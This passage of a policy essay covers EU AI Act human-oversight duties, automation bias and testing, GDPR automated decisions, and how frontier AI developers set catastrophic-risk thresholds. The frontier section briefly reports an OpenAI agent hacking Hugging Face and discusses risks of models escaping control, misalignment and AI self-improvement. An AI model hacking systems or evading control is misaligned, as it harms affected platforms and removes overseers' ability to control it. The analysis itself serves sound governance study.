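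The payments may explain part of the result. Most participants would have earned more by always following the model, whichever one they had, so the experiment rewarded them for accepting discriminatory advice. Employers can create a similar incentive. Thirteen participants took part in later interviews and workshops, where they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right, and asked for better guidance on when to override the model. The experiment measured which groups the professionals favoured, not how many wrong recommendations they overturned, so it does not provide values for d and f.

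A later American experiment found much stronger deference. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened candidates for 16 occupations with the help of simulated AI. Without AI, or with AI that had no racial preference, participants selected white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured the same group up to 90% of the time.

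*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* describes a randomised study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans. It reports that automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output, accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. That percentage does not show whether the assistance helped overall, since the clinicians may have made more errors without it.

Some reviewers do correct an algorithm's mistakes, such as the child welfare experts cited in a Parliament Magazine article that calls for mandatory tests of oversight. But in an experiment by the same authors, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

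Together, the experiments support Green's doubts about oversight in general, but they do not give a value of d that a standard could assume for every workplace. Reviewers trusted the machine too much in some studies and too little in others. A specification that protected only against excessive trust could make things worse in a workplace where people already ignored good advice.

### The legal duty concerning automation bias

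The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers "to remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, to their knowledge, this is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found little in the Act's legislative history to explain why the drafters named only this one.

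Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider cannot meet the duty just by warning people, for example by adding a sentence about automation bias to the manual. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a warning that changes nobody's behaviour is not effective. The Joint Research Centre's experiment supports their argument. Its researchers warned participants about the generic model in plain words just before they used it, and the model still influenced their choices.

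The law also places the explicit duty to address automation bias on the provider, which controls only some of the causes. The provider designs the interface and writes the instructions. The deployer sets each reviewer's caseload, which affects fatigue, and decides what training reviewers receive and whether they are held accountable for bad decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 26, which requires deployers to use competent and trained staff, plausibly obliges deployers to address automation bias too, although the article does not mention it.

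A provider that worries only about automation bias might design its system to make people suspicious. In the example with 1,000 cases, raising f from 4% to 6% would add 19 errors, and the reviewer would have to catch 68% of the system's errors instead of 30% to offset them. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have left excessive distrust out of the Act to protect human autonomy, even if people make some mistakes as a result. If so, legislators have implicitly weighed the two kinds of mistake, and some of the harm falls on people whom suspicious recruiters wrongly reject.

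Proving a breach would be difficult. One bad decision doesn't show that a reviewer was biased, because a careful reviewer would sometimes make the same decision. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the working conditions and records. Timestamps, for example, might show that a loan officer approved 60 recommendations in ten minutes.

Even an expert needs to know what an unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier use an example from Langer and colleagues, in which a provider requires women's selection rate to be at least 80% of men's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test, but an overseer might reasonably conclude that a difference of one person in so small a group is not unfair. If the overseer leaves the shortlist unchanged,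 an investigator can't easily tell whether that was good judgment or automation bias.

Automation bias also weakens an exemption in the Act. Some systems used in areas such as education and credit scoring are exempt from the high-risk rules if they pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Providers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that people may defer to a system meant only to support them, and that the duty concerning automation bias does not apply to exempt systems.

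### Testing oversight, and the cost of testing

An authority could check oversight with a checklist or an experiment. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare the two in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* A checklist might cover whether the overseer has received adequate training and whether there is a stop button. It is cheap, but a company could satisfy every item and still have reviewers who miss most errors. The list could also grow indefinitely, with items about skills, shift lengths or screen layout.

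In an experiment, real overseers would work with the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether the overseers spotted wrong outputs and overrode them correctly. This would measure d and f directly. Laux and Ruschemeier call such testing a potential "gold standard" for automation bias, but they expect legislators and standards bodies to be reluctant to prescribe it for all high-risk systems because of the cost.

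By a rough calculation, researchers would need about 80 wrong recommendations to estimate a catch rate of about 30% to within ten percentage points. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases, overseers would have to review about 1,600 cases, which would take about 107 hours at four minutes each. The researchers could plant more errors and use fewer cases, but overseers who keep finding mistakes may become more alert than they are in their normal work.

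107 hours is very little time for a welfare agency that decides hundreds of thousands of claims a year. A company with 20 employees that hires five people a year would spend more time on the test than on the hiring itself. The objection that testing takes too long is therefore convincing against testing every deployer but weak against testing the large ones. A provider could also run one test for all its small customers, although their reviewers might have less time or training than those in the test.

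Langer and colleagues raise further difficulties. The company would need people who can design psychological experiments, and it would have to decide whether to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff. Results from one workplace may not apply to another, and it often takes several studies to reach a reliable conclusion about a particular design, such as a way of explaining the system's output. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment where the checklist gives no clear answer, which seems a sensible use of limited money.

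They also warn about having no testable standard. Small businesses might avoid AI because they cannot tell what the law requires, while a less scrupulous company could defend almost any arrangement after the fact as the best one possible. A company that had set values of d and f before the test would at least be unable to use that excuse.

### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents. Article 22 can apply even if a human makes the final decision, so a bank does not necessarily avoid it by having an employee sign off each loan.

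In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. In the case, a lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was poor.

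Otherwise, people would have had a right they could not use. The bank could have said that a human made the decision, and it would not have known how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score, but could have said that it had not made the decision.

Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a system can satisfy the AI Act's duties on automation bias and oversight and still make decisions that count as automated under the GDPR. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) explains that Article 22 of the GDPR concerns whether a human took part in the decision, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight. A clerk who approves every recommendation takes part in each decision but provides no oversight. A supervisor who monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong may protect people better, despite taking no part in most decisions.

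The word "strongly" raises the same problem as "appropriate" and "acceptable", because the court attached no figure to it. A high rate of agreement between the reviewer and the system would be a poor measure. In the example with 1,000 cases, the reviewer left 947 recommendations unchanged, but a perfect reviewer who ignored the system would have agreed with 950. A bank could learn more by having its staff decide some applications before they see the score and again afterwards. If the score changed most of their decisions, they would be drawing strongly on it in any ordinary sense, but if it changed one in ten, a judge would have to decide whether they were.

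### The draft standard on oversight

European standards bodies gave human oversight its own draft in 2026. In February, ETUC's newsletter still described prEN 18229-1 as covering logging, transparency and human oversight. The Serbian institute ISS recorded prEN 18229-3 as a new project on 11 March, at first with transparency included. DIN published a version on 7 August and took comments on it until 7 October. That version is called "Human oversight" and covers only that subject, while Part 1 now covers logging. Older guidance can therefore mislead providers. For example, the oversight guide from Spain's supervisor, AESIA, refers them to prEN 18229-1.

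The draft applies to every sector and is mainly for providers. Its table of contents, which DIN has published, combines features, staffing and at least one kind of test:

- Overseers need functions to disregard, override and reverse an output, and to bring the system to a safe state.
- Clauses on staffing cover overload, training material and reviews of who has which oversight task.
- For automation bias, there is a clause on awareness and another on testing.
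- For remote biometric identification, the draft covers technical means of preventing unreviewed matches from getting out, and mechanisms to keep the reviewers independent of each other.

The biometric clauses show what engineers can add to a rule set by legislators. The Act requires two separate confirmations, and software can hide each reviewer's verdict from the other until both have finished. The companion draft on logging has a clause on these reviewers, which should help an investigator find out who confirmed a false match.

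The draft also links oversight to risk management. Providers identify what could go wrong and how quickly someone would have to react, then choose among continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the event. This makes "commensurate" more specific. Review after the event may be enough for a wrongly rejected job applicant, whom the employer can still invite a week later, but a family that loses its benefits may miss the rent before anyone looks at the file. An engineer can estimate how long each harm takes to occur, but someone must also decide how many families may wrongly lose their benefits before the agency needs a reviewer for every case. That is a question about acceptable risk, which the draft risk standard leaves to the provider.

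International guidance on human oversight of AI, ISO/IEC 42105, was still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité. As guidance, it would not require anyone to catch a particular share of errors.

The clause on testing for automation bias matters most for outcomes, but it is short. The clauses on awareness and testing, and the one that follows them, all begin on the same page. That leaves little room for test designs and pass marks suited to hiring, lending and welfare, so providers will probably have to choose their own. Even without a pass mark, a firm requirement to test would go further than Laux and Ruschemeier expected of a standards body. It would also produce the figures for d and f that reviewers' employers now mostly lack.

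## Frontier AI models: setting limits on catastrophic risk

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They might contribute to harms that are very rare or have never happened. Their developers worry about biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks on critical systems, and models that escape human control. Nobody can count how often a model helps someone start a pandemic the way an employer can count the errors its reviewers miss in a few hundred test cases.

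A clean record proves very little about such harms. Suppose frontier models go four years without causing a catastrophe. If catastrophes occur at a constant rate, the formula used earlier for fatal car crashes shows only that the rate is below 0.75 a year, with 95% confidence (2.996 / 4). At a rate of 0.75 a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the fifth year would be 53%. The true risk may be far lower, but four years is too short a period to establish that. Developers also replace their models every few months, so the early years are weak evidence about the latest models.

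Nuclear engineers also had few accidents to count, but they could estimate the risk of one from the failure rates of components. An AI model has no components with known failure rates, and much of the danger depends on what attackers choose to do. Near misses help a little, because researchers can learn from them which failures are possible. In July 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). But researchers have to guess how many near misses there are for every catastrophe.

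### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which is risk specific to the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. This threshold is easy to check and determines who must follow the rules, but it does not limit how much risk they may take.

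Developers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in 2025. The code's chapter on safety and security, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, takes a developer through four steps before it releases a model:

1. It identifies the systemic risks and writes scenarios for each.
2. It tests the model, works out how the harm could come about, and estimates its probability and severity.
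3. It compares the results with risk tiers that it has defined itself, allowing for a safety margin.
4. It proceeds only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again.

The tiers must be measurable and defined by model capabilities, and at least one must be beyond what the model can currently do. The developer must also explain why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable, but the code does not define "acceptable". The estimates in the second step can be in words rather than numbers, such as "moderate", or "unlikely" combined with "high impact".

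| | What the code requires | What the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Measurable tiers, with at least one not yet reached | Where the tiers lie and how much risk is acceptable |
| Method | State-of-the-art tests and risk modelling, and a safety margin | Which tests to use and how large a margin |
| Procedure | A written framework, a justification for each release, and a review at least once a year | Whether outsiders such as governments have a say in releases |

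The draft standard prEN 18228 similarly leaves the criteria to the provider, but the code provides for more outside scrutiny. A developer must send its full framework to the Commission's AI Office within five business days of confirming it. Before each release, it must also report why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. This report is useful because it commits the developer to something others can check later.

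The safety margin has to cover testing errors, improvements to the model after the assessment, and safeguards that people get around. For example, a developer might consider a model too dangerous if it can complete half the steps of a simulated cyberattack. If the developer's past tests typically underestimated a model's ability by five percentage points, and once by 15, it should act when a model completes 45% of the steps to allow for the typical error, or 35% to allow for the worst. Engineers can measure these errors, but the developer decides which one to guard against.

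Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, originally used a fixed sixfold buffer in its testing. It dropped the number in 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise figure.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defends the code's approach, arguing that developers who define their tiers in advance cannot adjust their tolerance when they want to release a model. This is an advantage over deciding case by case. But the code lets developers update their frameworks if they record how and why, so the protection depends on somebody reading the changes and objecting to the bad ones.

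### What the AI Office has enforced

The AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time, according to Stan. The experts who led the chapter's drafting had recommended an AI safety unit of 100.

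Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. By late November, the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices in response.

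The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from October, interprets another part of the code, on who inside a company should oversee, own and monitor risks, and who should provide assurance. Like the requests for information, this is procedural. It might reveal that nobody at a company was responsible for a bad decision, but it gives no guidance on how much risk a responsible person may accept.

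Martino Lena objects that the Office is enforcing the law using definitions that companies partly wrote. She proposes a public taxonomy of the choices involved, such as what "safe" means and when to stop testing, without prescribing how companies should make them. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups call on the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers report, because the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations.

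Verification would expose a developer that misreported its test results, but it would not help if the developer reported them honestly and had set a lax tier. The Office would then have to reject the developer's justification and explain why the risk was unacceptable. That decision would give other developers their first real indication of how much risk the EU will accept.

### Two companies' thresholds

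Anthropic and OpenAI had voluntary safety policies before the code existed. Both companies now address legal requirements in separate documents, such as the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI (2026) announced in May. The voluntary policies are still the best guide to how the companies think about limits. The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026, with the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

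| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Harm the policy is meant to prevent | Existential threats, destabilisation of global systems and similar harms | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
| Capabilities or uses that call for stronger safeguards | Help with chemical or biological weapons, reliance on AI that could carry out sabotage, automated research | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement |
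| Stated limit on the probability of harm | None | None |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee |

Most of the thresholds are qualitative. A model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices trying to create a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic has a similar threshold for models that "significantly help" people with basic technical training. Researchers can investigate this by giving harmless laboratory tasks to volunteers, only some of whom can use the model. If the volunteers with the model complete 30% more steps, somebody still has to decide whether that counts as meaningful assistance.

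They also need to know what to compare the model with. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. Either baseline will make a new model look more dangerous than a comparison with its current rivals would. An old baseline also keeps the standard from loosening each time a competitor releases a risky model.

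OpenAI and Anthropic both set a numerical threshold for one hazard, AI that speeds up AI development. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, if automation is a plausible cause and even greater acceleration seems likely to follow. In Anthropic's example, the baseline is a ninefold gain per year, so doubling the rate would produce an 81-fold gain in a year. Measured from the same baseline, a threefold acceleration would exceed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. Each policy also has an alternative test, based on whether AI can do the work of researchers. Neither company derives its number from the probability of a catastrophe.

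Even a numerical threshold can be hard to apply. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met its research threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that in the documentation for its newest released model, dated one day earlier, Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, since one is about a model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. But which one the company relies on matters, because its policy automatically requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report only if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold. For other reports, review is compulsory only if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust,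 an oversight body, requests it.

Anthropic also describes likelihoods in words. A heading in its August *Risk Report* (2026) calls severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) "very unlikely". One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 5% and another 0.1%. The risk of disaster is smaller than either figure, because misalignment would still have to lead to one, but a reader cannot tell whether that risk is small enough to meet a limit like those for nuclear plants.

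### How the companies have revised their limits

OpenAI once committed not to release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that, under the 2025 revision of OpenAI's framework, the company would consider releasing a high-risk model with appropriate safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. The revision also moved the risk of AI persuasion out of the framework, although OpenAI kept other restrictions on political uses.

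On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. By 18 August, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first Critical model and described stronger safeguards for its release.

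The 2025 framework had not specified what safeguards a Critical model needed, but it required OpenAI to halt further development until the company had specified them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticized this gap and the lack of any required level of assurance. A company can have good reasons to revise a policy after learning what a real model can do, but if its model is already near the limit, it also knows what it would lose under each possible wording.

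Anthropic made a more fundamental change when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. A 2025 version had allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the capability thresholds or had the required safeguards. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and no longer commits Anthropic to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic explains that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

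Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July. One revision narrowed the research threshold, so that fast progress does not count if AI is only offsetting a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Its policy page still listed the July version as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). Outsiders can follow these changes because the company publishes a changelog and marked-up copies. Article 9 does not require that much disclosure from companies that sell hiring tools.

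### Deriving capability thresholds from a limit on risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes starting with the risk, whereas the companies start with capabilities that seem dangerous. A developer or regulator would first set the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given severity, as regulators in other industries do, and then work out which capabilities would push the risk over that limit. Developers would base decisions mainly on these capability thresholds, because they can test what a model does more reliably than they can estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

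The following example, with invented figures, shows how the derivation could work. Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills thousands. Fifty groups attempt such an attack each year, and without the model each has a one-in-a-million chance of success. The yearly chance of a successful attack is then about

50 × 0.000001 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000.

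The limit allows this to rise by 0.0001, which would triple it to 0.00015. The model must therefore not increase each group's chance of success more than threefold, and developers can design tests for signs of an increase that large.

The result depends heavily on how many groups there are.

| Groups that try each year | Yearly chance without the model | Permitted multiple of each group's chance |
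|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 200,000 | 21 |
| 50 | 1 in 20,000 | 3 |
| 500 | 1 in 2,000 | 1.2 |

Intelligence agencies may have some idea of the number of groups, but nobody has good data on their chance of success, and an error in that figure matters just as much. A developer could choose the figure that gives the most convenient threshold. This is a strong reason not to base a release decision on a risk estimate alone.

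The derivation is still worth doing. Experts who disagree about whether a model's help is "meaningful" have little to discuss, but evidence could narrow a disagreement about whether there are 50 groups or 500. The derivation also separates the question of how many groups there are from the choice of 1 in 10,000, which evidence about terrorists cannot settle.

The EU's code requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm, and lets them include risk estimates in the definitions of their risk tiers. But developers may express the estimates in words, and they don't have to derive the tiers from any limit on risk.

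### A severity without a probability

Some legislators have set numerical thresholds for severity alone. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53, defines catastrophic risk as deaths or damage above a stated amount. Anthropic deliberately uses the term in its ordinary sense in its own policy and addresses such statutory thresholds elsewhere. Much like the California law, OpenAI defines severe harm by its scale, as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

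A severity threshold determines which harms count, but not how likely they can be before the risk is unacceptable. For example, two models might each be able to contribute to an attack that kills 5,000 people, with a yearly chance of 1 in 10 for the first and 1 in a million for the second. Both pose a risk of severe harm as OpenAI defines it, but the expected number of deaths per year is 500 for the first and 0.005 for the second. HSE's criterion for major accidents at industrial sites specifies both severity (50 deaths) and frequency (1 in 5,000 a year). Without the frequency, an inspector could not use it to decide whether a site was too dangerous.

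A severity threshold can also exclude harms that add up. Twenty separate attacks that each killed 200 people would cause 4,000 deaths, but no single attack would reach the threshold of thousands in OpenAI's definition. OpenAI has other safeguards for smaller harms, and says it set a high threshold so that the worst risks would get enough attention. That is a sensible way to allocate attention, but it doesn't make harms below the threshold more acceptable.

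Legislators can reasonably defend leaving out the probability. If they required the chance of a catastrophe to be below 1 in 10,000 a year, nobody could currently show whether a model complied. A severity figure is at least usable in a transparency law, because developers know which scenarios they have to analyse and disclose. However, such a definition does not settle how much risk is acceptable.

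### Whether developers may set their own limits

The best argument for letting developers set their own limits is that they know most about their models and can change course quickly. Anthropic found that its most accurate tests changed too often for its own board to approve them in advance, and a legislature would be much slower. In 2024 it also stopped automatically requiring stricter safeguards for models that could replicate themselves, because it concluded that the level of ability it had originally chosen did not justify them. If a regulator had written that threshold into law in 2023, developers might still be spending money on the wrong precaution. As long as governments set no limits, critics can hold a company to the limits it has chosen and published.

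The people who would die in a pandemic have no say in a company's decision to release a model and may never use its products. The company earns money from a release and loses customers if it waits. Technical expertise in how much a model would help an attacker gives nobody special authority to decide how much additional danger other people should face.

A company can also follow the form of the rules without making its models safe enough. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a sample safety framework based mainly on the EU's code and partly on California's law, but said it did not believe the sample "reduces risks to acceptable levels". This suggests that having a framework with all the expected headings is poor evidence of safety. It does not prove that the code itself is inadequate, because METR also doubted that the sample was fully compliant or state-of-the-art,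 as the code requires.

The developers accept part of the criticism. Anthropic writes that the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. In June 2026 it called for governments to have the authority to block risky models (Constantin, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, 2026). Amodei, its chief executive, proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). These calls make it harder to argue that self-regulation is enough, though they do not show that the company's present limits are wrong.

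Competition creates a further problem that even a conscientious developer cannot solve. Suppose ten developers each create an independent 1% chance of catastrophe per year, for a combined chance of 9.6%. If one of them stops, the total falls only to 8.6%, and its customers may move to a less careful rival. Each developer can therefore argue that stopping alone would achieve little. Anthropic's policy allows for this reasoning, although its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any release that depends heavily on it. All ten developers could follow their own policies without anyone having decided that a 9.6% chance was acceptable, and none of them can cap the total.

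## Who should decide: answers from standards bodies and regulators

Frontier developers set their own limits partly because governments have not set any. For high-risk systems, EU legislators left the details to standards committees, and the draft risk standard prEN 18228 now leaves each provider to decide what risk is acceptable. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) warned of this outcome in a paper on the proposed AI Act and described three options for a standards committee facing a question that depends on values.

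### Three courses for a committee

A standards committee could decide what is acceptable itself. For example, it could require that a hiring tool's rejection rate for qualified women be no more than five percentage points higher than its rate for qualified men. Laux and colleagues object that such a rule would have doubtful democratic legitimacy, because standard-setting is a technical discussion that tends to exclude people without expertise, including the public.

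A committee could instead include only what people already agree on, which Laux and colleagues call consensus tracking. They studied the history of one major standards body and found that it had usually done this. For example, most people agree that providers should test hiring tools for discrimination but disagree about how much inequality is too much, so the committee requires testing without setting a limit. Laux and colleagues argue that the resulting standard gives a false sense of safety and only postpones the hard question, leaving AI developers or users to answer it instead of regulators.

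One proposal, "ethical disclosure by default", is for a standard to set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting. Local stakeholders would then use the results to judge whether a system was acceptable. Providers would have less discretion over which tests to run and which results to publish.

Suppose a city council wants software to flag suspicious benefit claims. The council receives 10,000 claims a year, of which 100 are fraudulent, and the provider has to publish these results for three settings. All the figures are invented.

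| Setting | Fraudulent claims flagged, of 100 | Honest claims flagged, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 50 | 99 |
| Medium | 70 | 396 |
| Broad | 85 | 1,485 |

Moving from narrow to medium catches 20 more frauds and puts 297 more honest claimants under investigation, about 15 for each extra fraud. Moving from medium to broad puts about 73 more honest claimants under investigation for each extra fraud. In this case, disclosure lets the right people decide, because councillors can debate those figures without understanding the software, and voters can remove councillors who choose badly.

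### Who reads the disclosures, and who can refuse

The council is unusually well placed to use the figures because it answers to both the taxpayers who lose money to fraud and the claimants whom the software wrongly flags, and it can refuse to buy the software. A private employer can also refuse to buy a hiring tool, but it gains from faster recruitment while rejected applicants bear most of the harm. Applicants could read the same figures, but they can refuse the tool only by giving up on the job.

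Others could refuse a system on behalf of the people it affects if the law let them. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers' representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but it gives the representatives no veto, and they represent current staff rather than applicants. The Act also requires some deployers to do a fundamental rights impact assessment. The assessment lists the groups likely to be affected, the risks to them and the measures planned in response, according to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024). Standardised test results would make these assessments much better informed, but a standards committee can only make providers publish results, and legislation is needed to give anyone the power to act on them.

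When decisions are local, protection also varies from place to place. If one city chooses the narrow setting and its neighbour the broad one, an honest claimant is 15 times as likely to face an investigation in the second city. Local democracy may justify that difference when the harm is a short interview, but the difference is harder to accept when the harm is discrimination, because people have the same right not to suffer it wherever they live. Disclosure therefore works better in addition to a legal minimum than in place of one.

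The committee would still make some normative choices, because it would choose which information providers must disclose. The table for the city council does not show how many of the flagged honest claimants were immigrants or disabled people, and councillors who never see those figures may not think to ask for them. That choice gives the committee less power than setting how much error is acceptable, and outsiders can challenge it more easily, but it is the kind of choice that Veale listed.

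British police use of face recognition offers some evidence that publishing test results matters. Police chiefs learned of the software's bias over a year before the Home Office published the results, and outsiders could object only after publication. Even then, their objections did not oblige any force to change its threshold.

### Thresholds for one sector at a time

Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, propose two layers of standards. A general standard would specify methods, documents and evidence for every kind of AI system. A profile for each sector would add thresholds, because a miss rate that people accept in content moderation would be too high for medical diagnosis.

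For example, the general standard might describe how to test whether a system's confidence estimates are accurate. A clinical profile would require those estimates to be accurate for specified demographic groups and set a minimum sensitivity and specificity for triage software. A railway profile could use the same tests with different thresholds. Laboratories could reuse their tools and expertise, and providers would know which figures to meet.

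The proposal would avoid Veale's dilemma, in which a single standard covering every high-risk system is either too vague to help or too specific to fit. Medical device standards developed the same way, with a general process in ISO 14971 and numerical limits in standards for particular equipment.

Bisconti and Galisai are less helpful on who should choose the thresholds. Their most convincing examples rely on institutions that already weigh harms, such as the agencies that assess health technologies and the authorities that approve vehicles. Recruitment has no equivalent, and if the same kind of committee wrote the profile for hiring tools, the objection about democratic legitimacy would apply there too. But a narrower subject makes the objection easier to address, because the committee can identify and invite the people affected, which no committee could do for a standard that covers both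 exam scoring and border control.

Bisconti and Galisai warn that a safeguard could also go unchecked if a sector's regulator and the AI regulator each assume that the other is checking it, so they recommend joint work and training. Where nobody knows the right threshold yet, they suggest releasing a system in stages and watching for early signs of harm. This has the same drawback as the gradual release of self-driving cars.

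### Levels set by public authorities

The Commission could write the missing levels itself, as common specifications. Article 41 of the AI Act allows this if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that do not comply with the request or insufficiently address fundamental rights. Representatives of the member states vote on the text, so national ministers can be held to account for it in a way that nobody can for a standards committee's draft.

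The European Commission has been reluctant to use this power. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it said it was not planning common specifications for the AI Act, although it was concerned about the delays. It would reconsider if it found the finished standards deficient.

Other bodies have practical objections. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), describes an unresolved copyright problem that affects whether common specifications can be accessible and compatible with international standards. It also warns that extending them to more laws before the EU reforms its standards system could cause fragmentation and uncertainty. *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*, by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation,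 mentions that KAN published its own critical assessment in 2024.

The Commission could reduce these problems of quality and coordination by hiring experts and building on existing standards. A constitutional objection is harder to answer. EU law reserves the essential elements of legislation for the legislators, and critics could argue that the acceptable amount of discrimination is one of those elements. The same argument would apply more strongly to a private committee.

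Guidelines would be quicker, and the Commission told the Ombudsman that it might issue some to fill the gaps left by late standards. They can contain numbers, such as the 80% rule for hiring that provider A borrowed in the earlier example. The American agencies that wrote the rule treated it as evidence of adverse impact if a group's selection rate was below 80% of the highest group's rate, but a smaller gap could also count against an employer. Officials can use such a figure to decide where to look first and still treat unusual cases differently.

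However, companies may treat such a figure as a safe limit. Provider A stopped looking for discrimination once its tool passed, even though the tool rejected qualified women more often than qualified men. Guidelines also do not bind the courts, so a company that follows them could still lose a case. Because the Commission can change guidelines without a vote in Parliament, it can correct them more easily than a law, but a later Commission could also weaken them.

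Officials could instead approve each system before sale, as the FDA did with IDx-DR, the eye-disease software. They can consider who will use a product, what care or service it replaces, and which errors it makes, so they don't need to set a single acceptable level of risk or accuracy for all uses. But they may not publish why they chose a particular level, as with IDx-DR's accuracy goals.

Approval also takes a lot of staff. If providers submitted 2,000 hiring tools and each review took 30 working days, the authority would need about 300 full-time officials, assuming 200 working days a year. Even the AI Office's unit for evaluating the largest models had only 36 staff in August. Case-by-case approval is realistic for a few products that could kill or seriously injure people, but probably not for every system in Annex III. An authority could instead review a sample of systems and publish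 its reasons, which would give other providers some guidance.

### Two judgments on who makes the law

The EU's Court of Justice has twice ruled on the legal status of harmonised standards. The first case, *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt*, arose from a dispute over crushed stone supplied for a building in Ireland. In October 2016 the court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, although private organisations write them. It referred to the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of those organisations' work.

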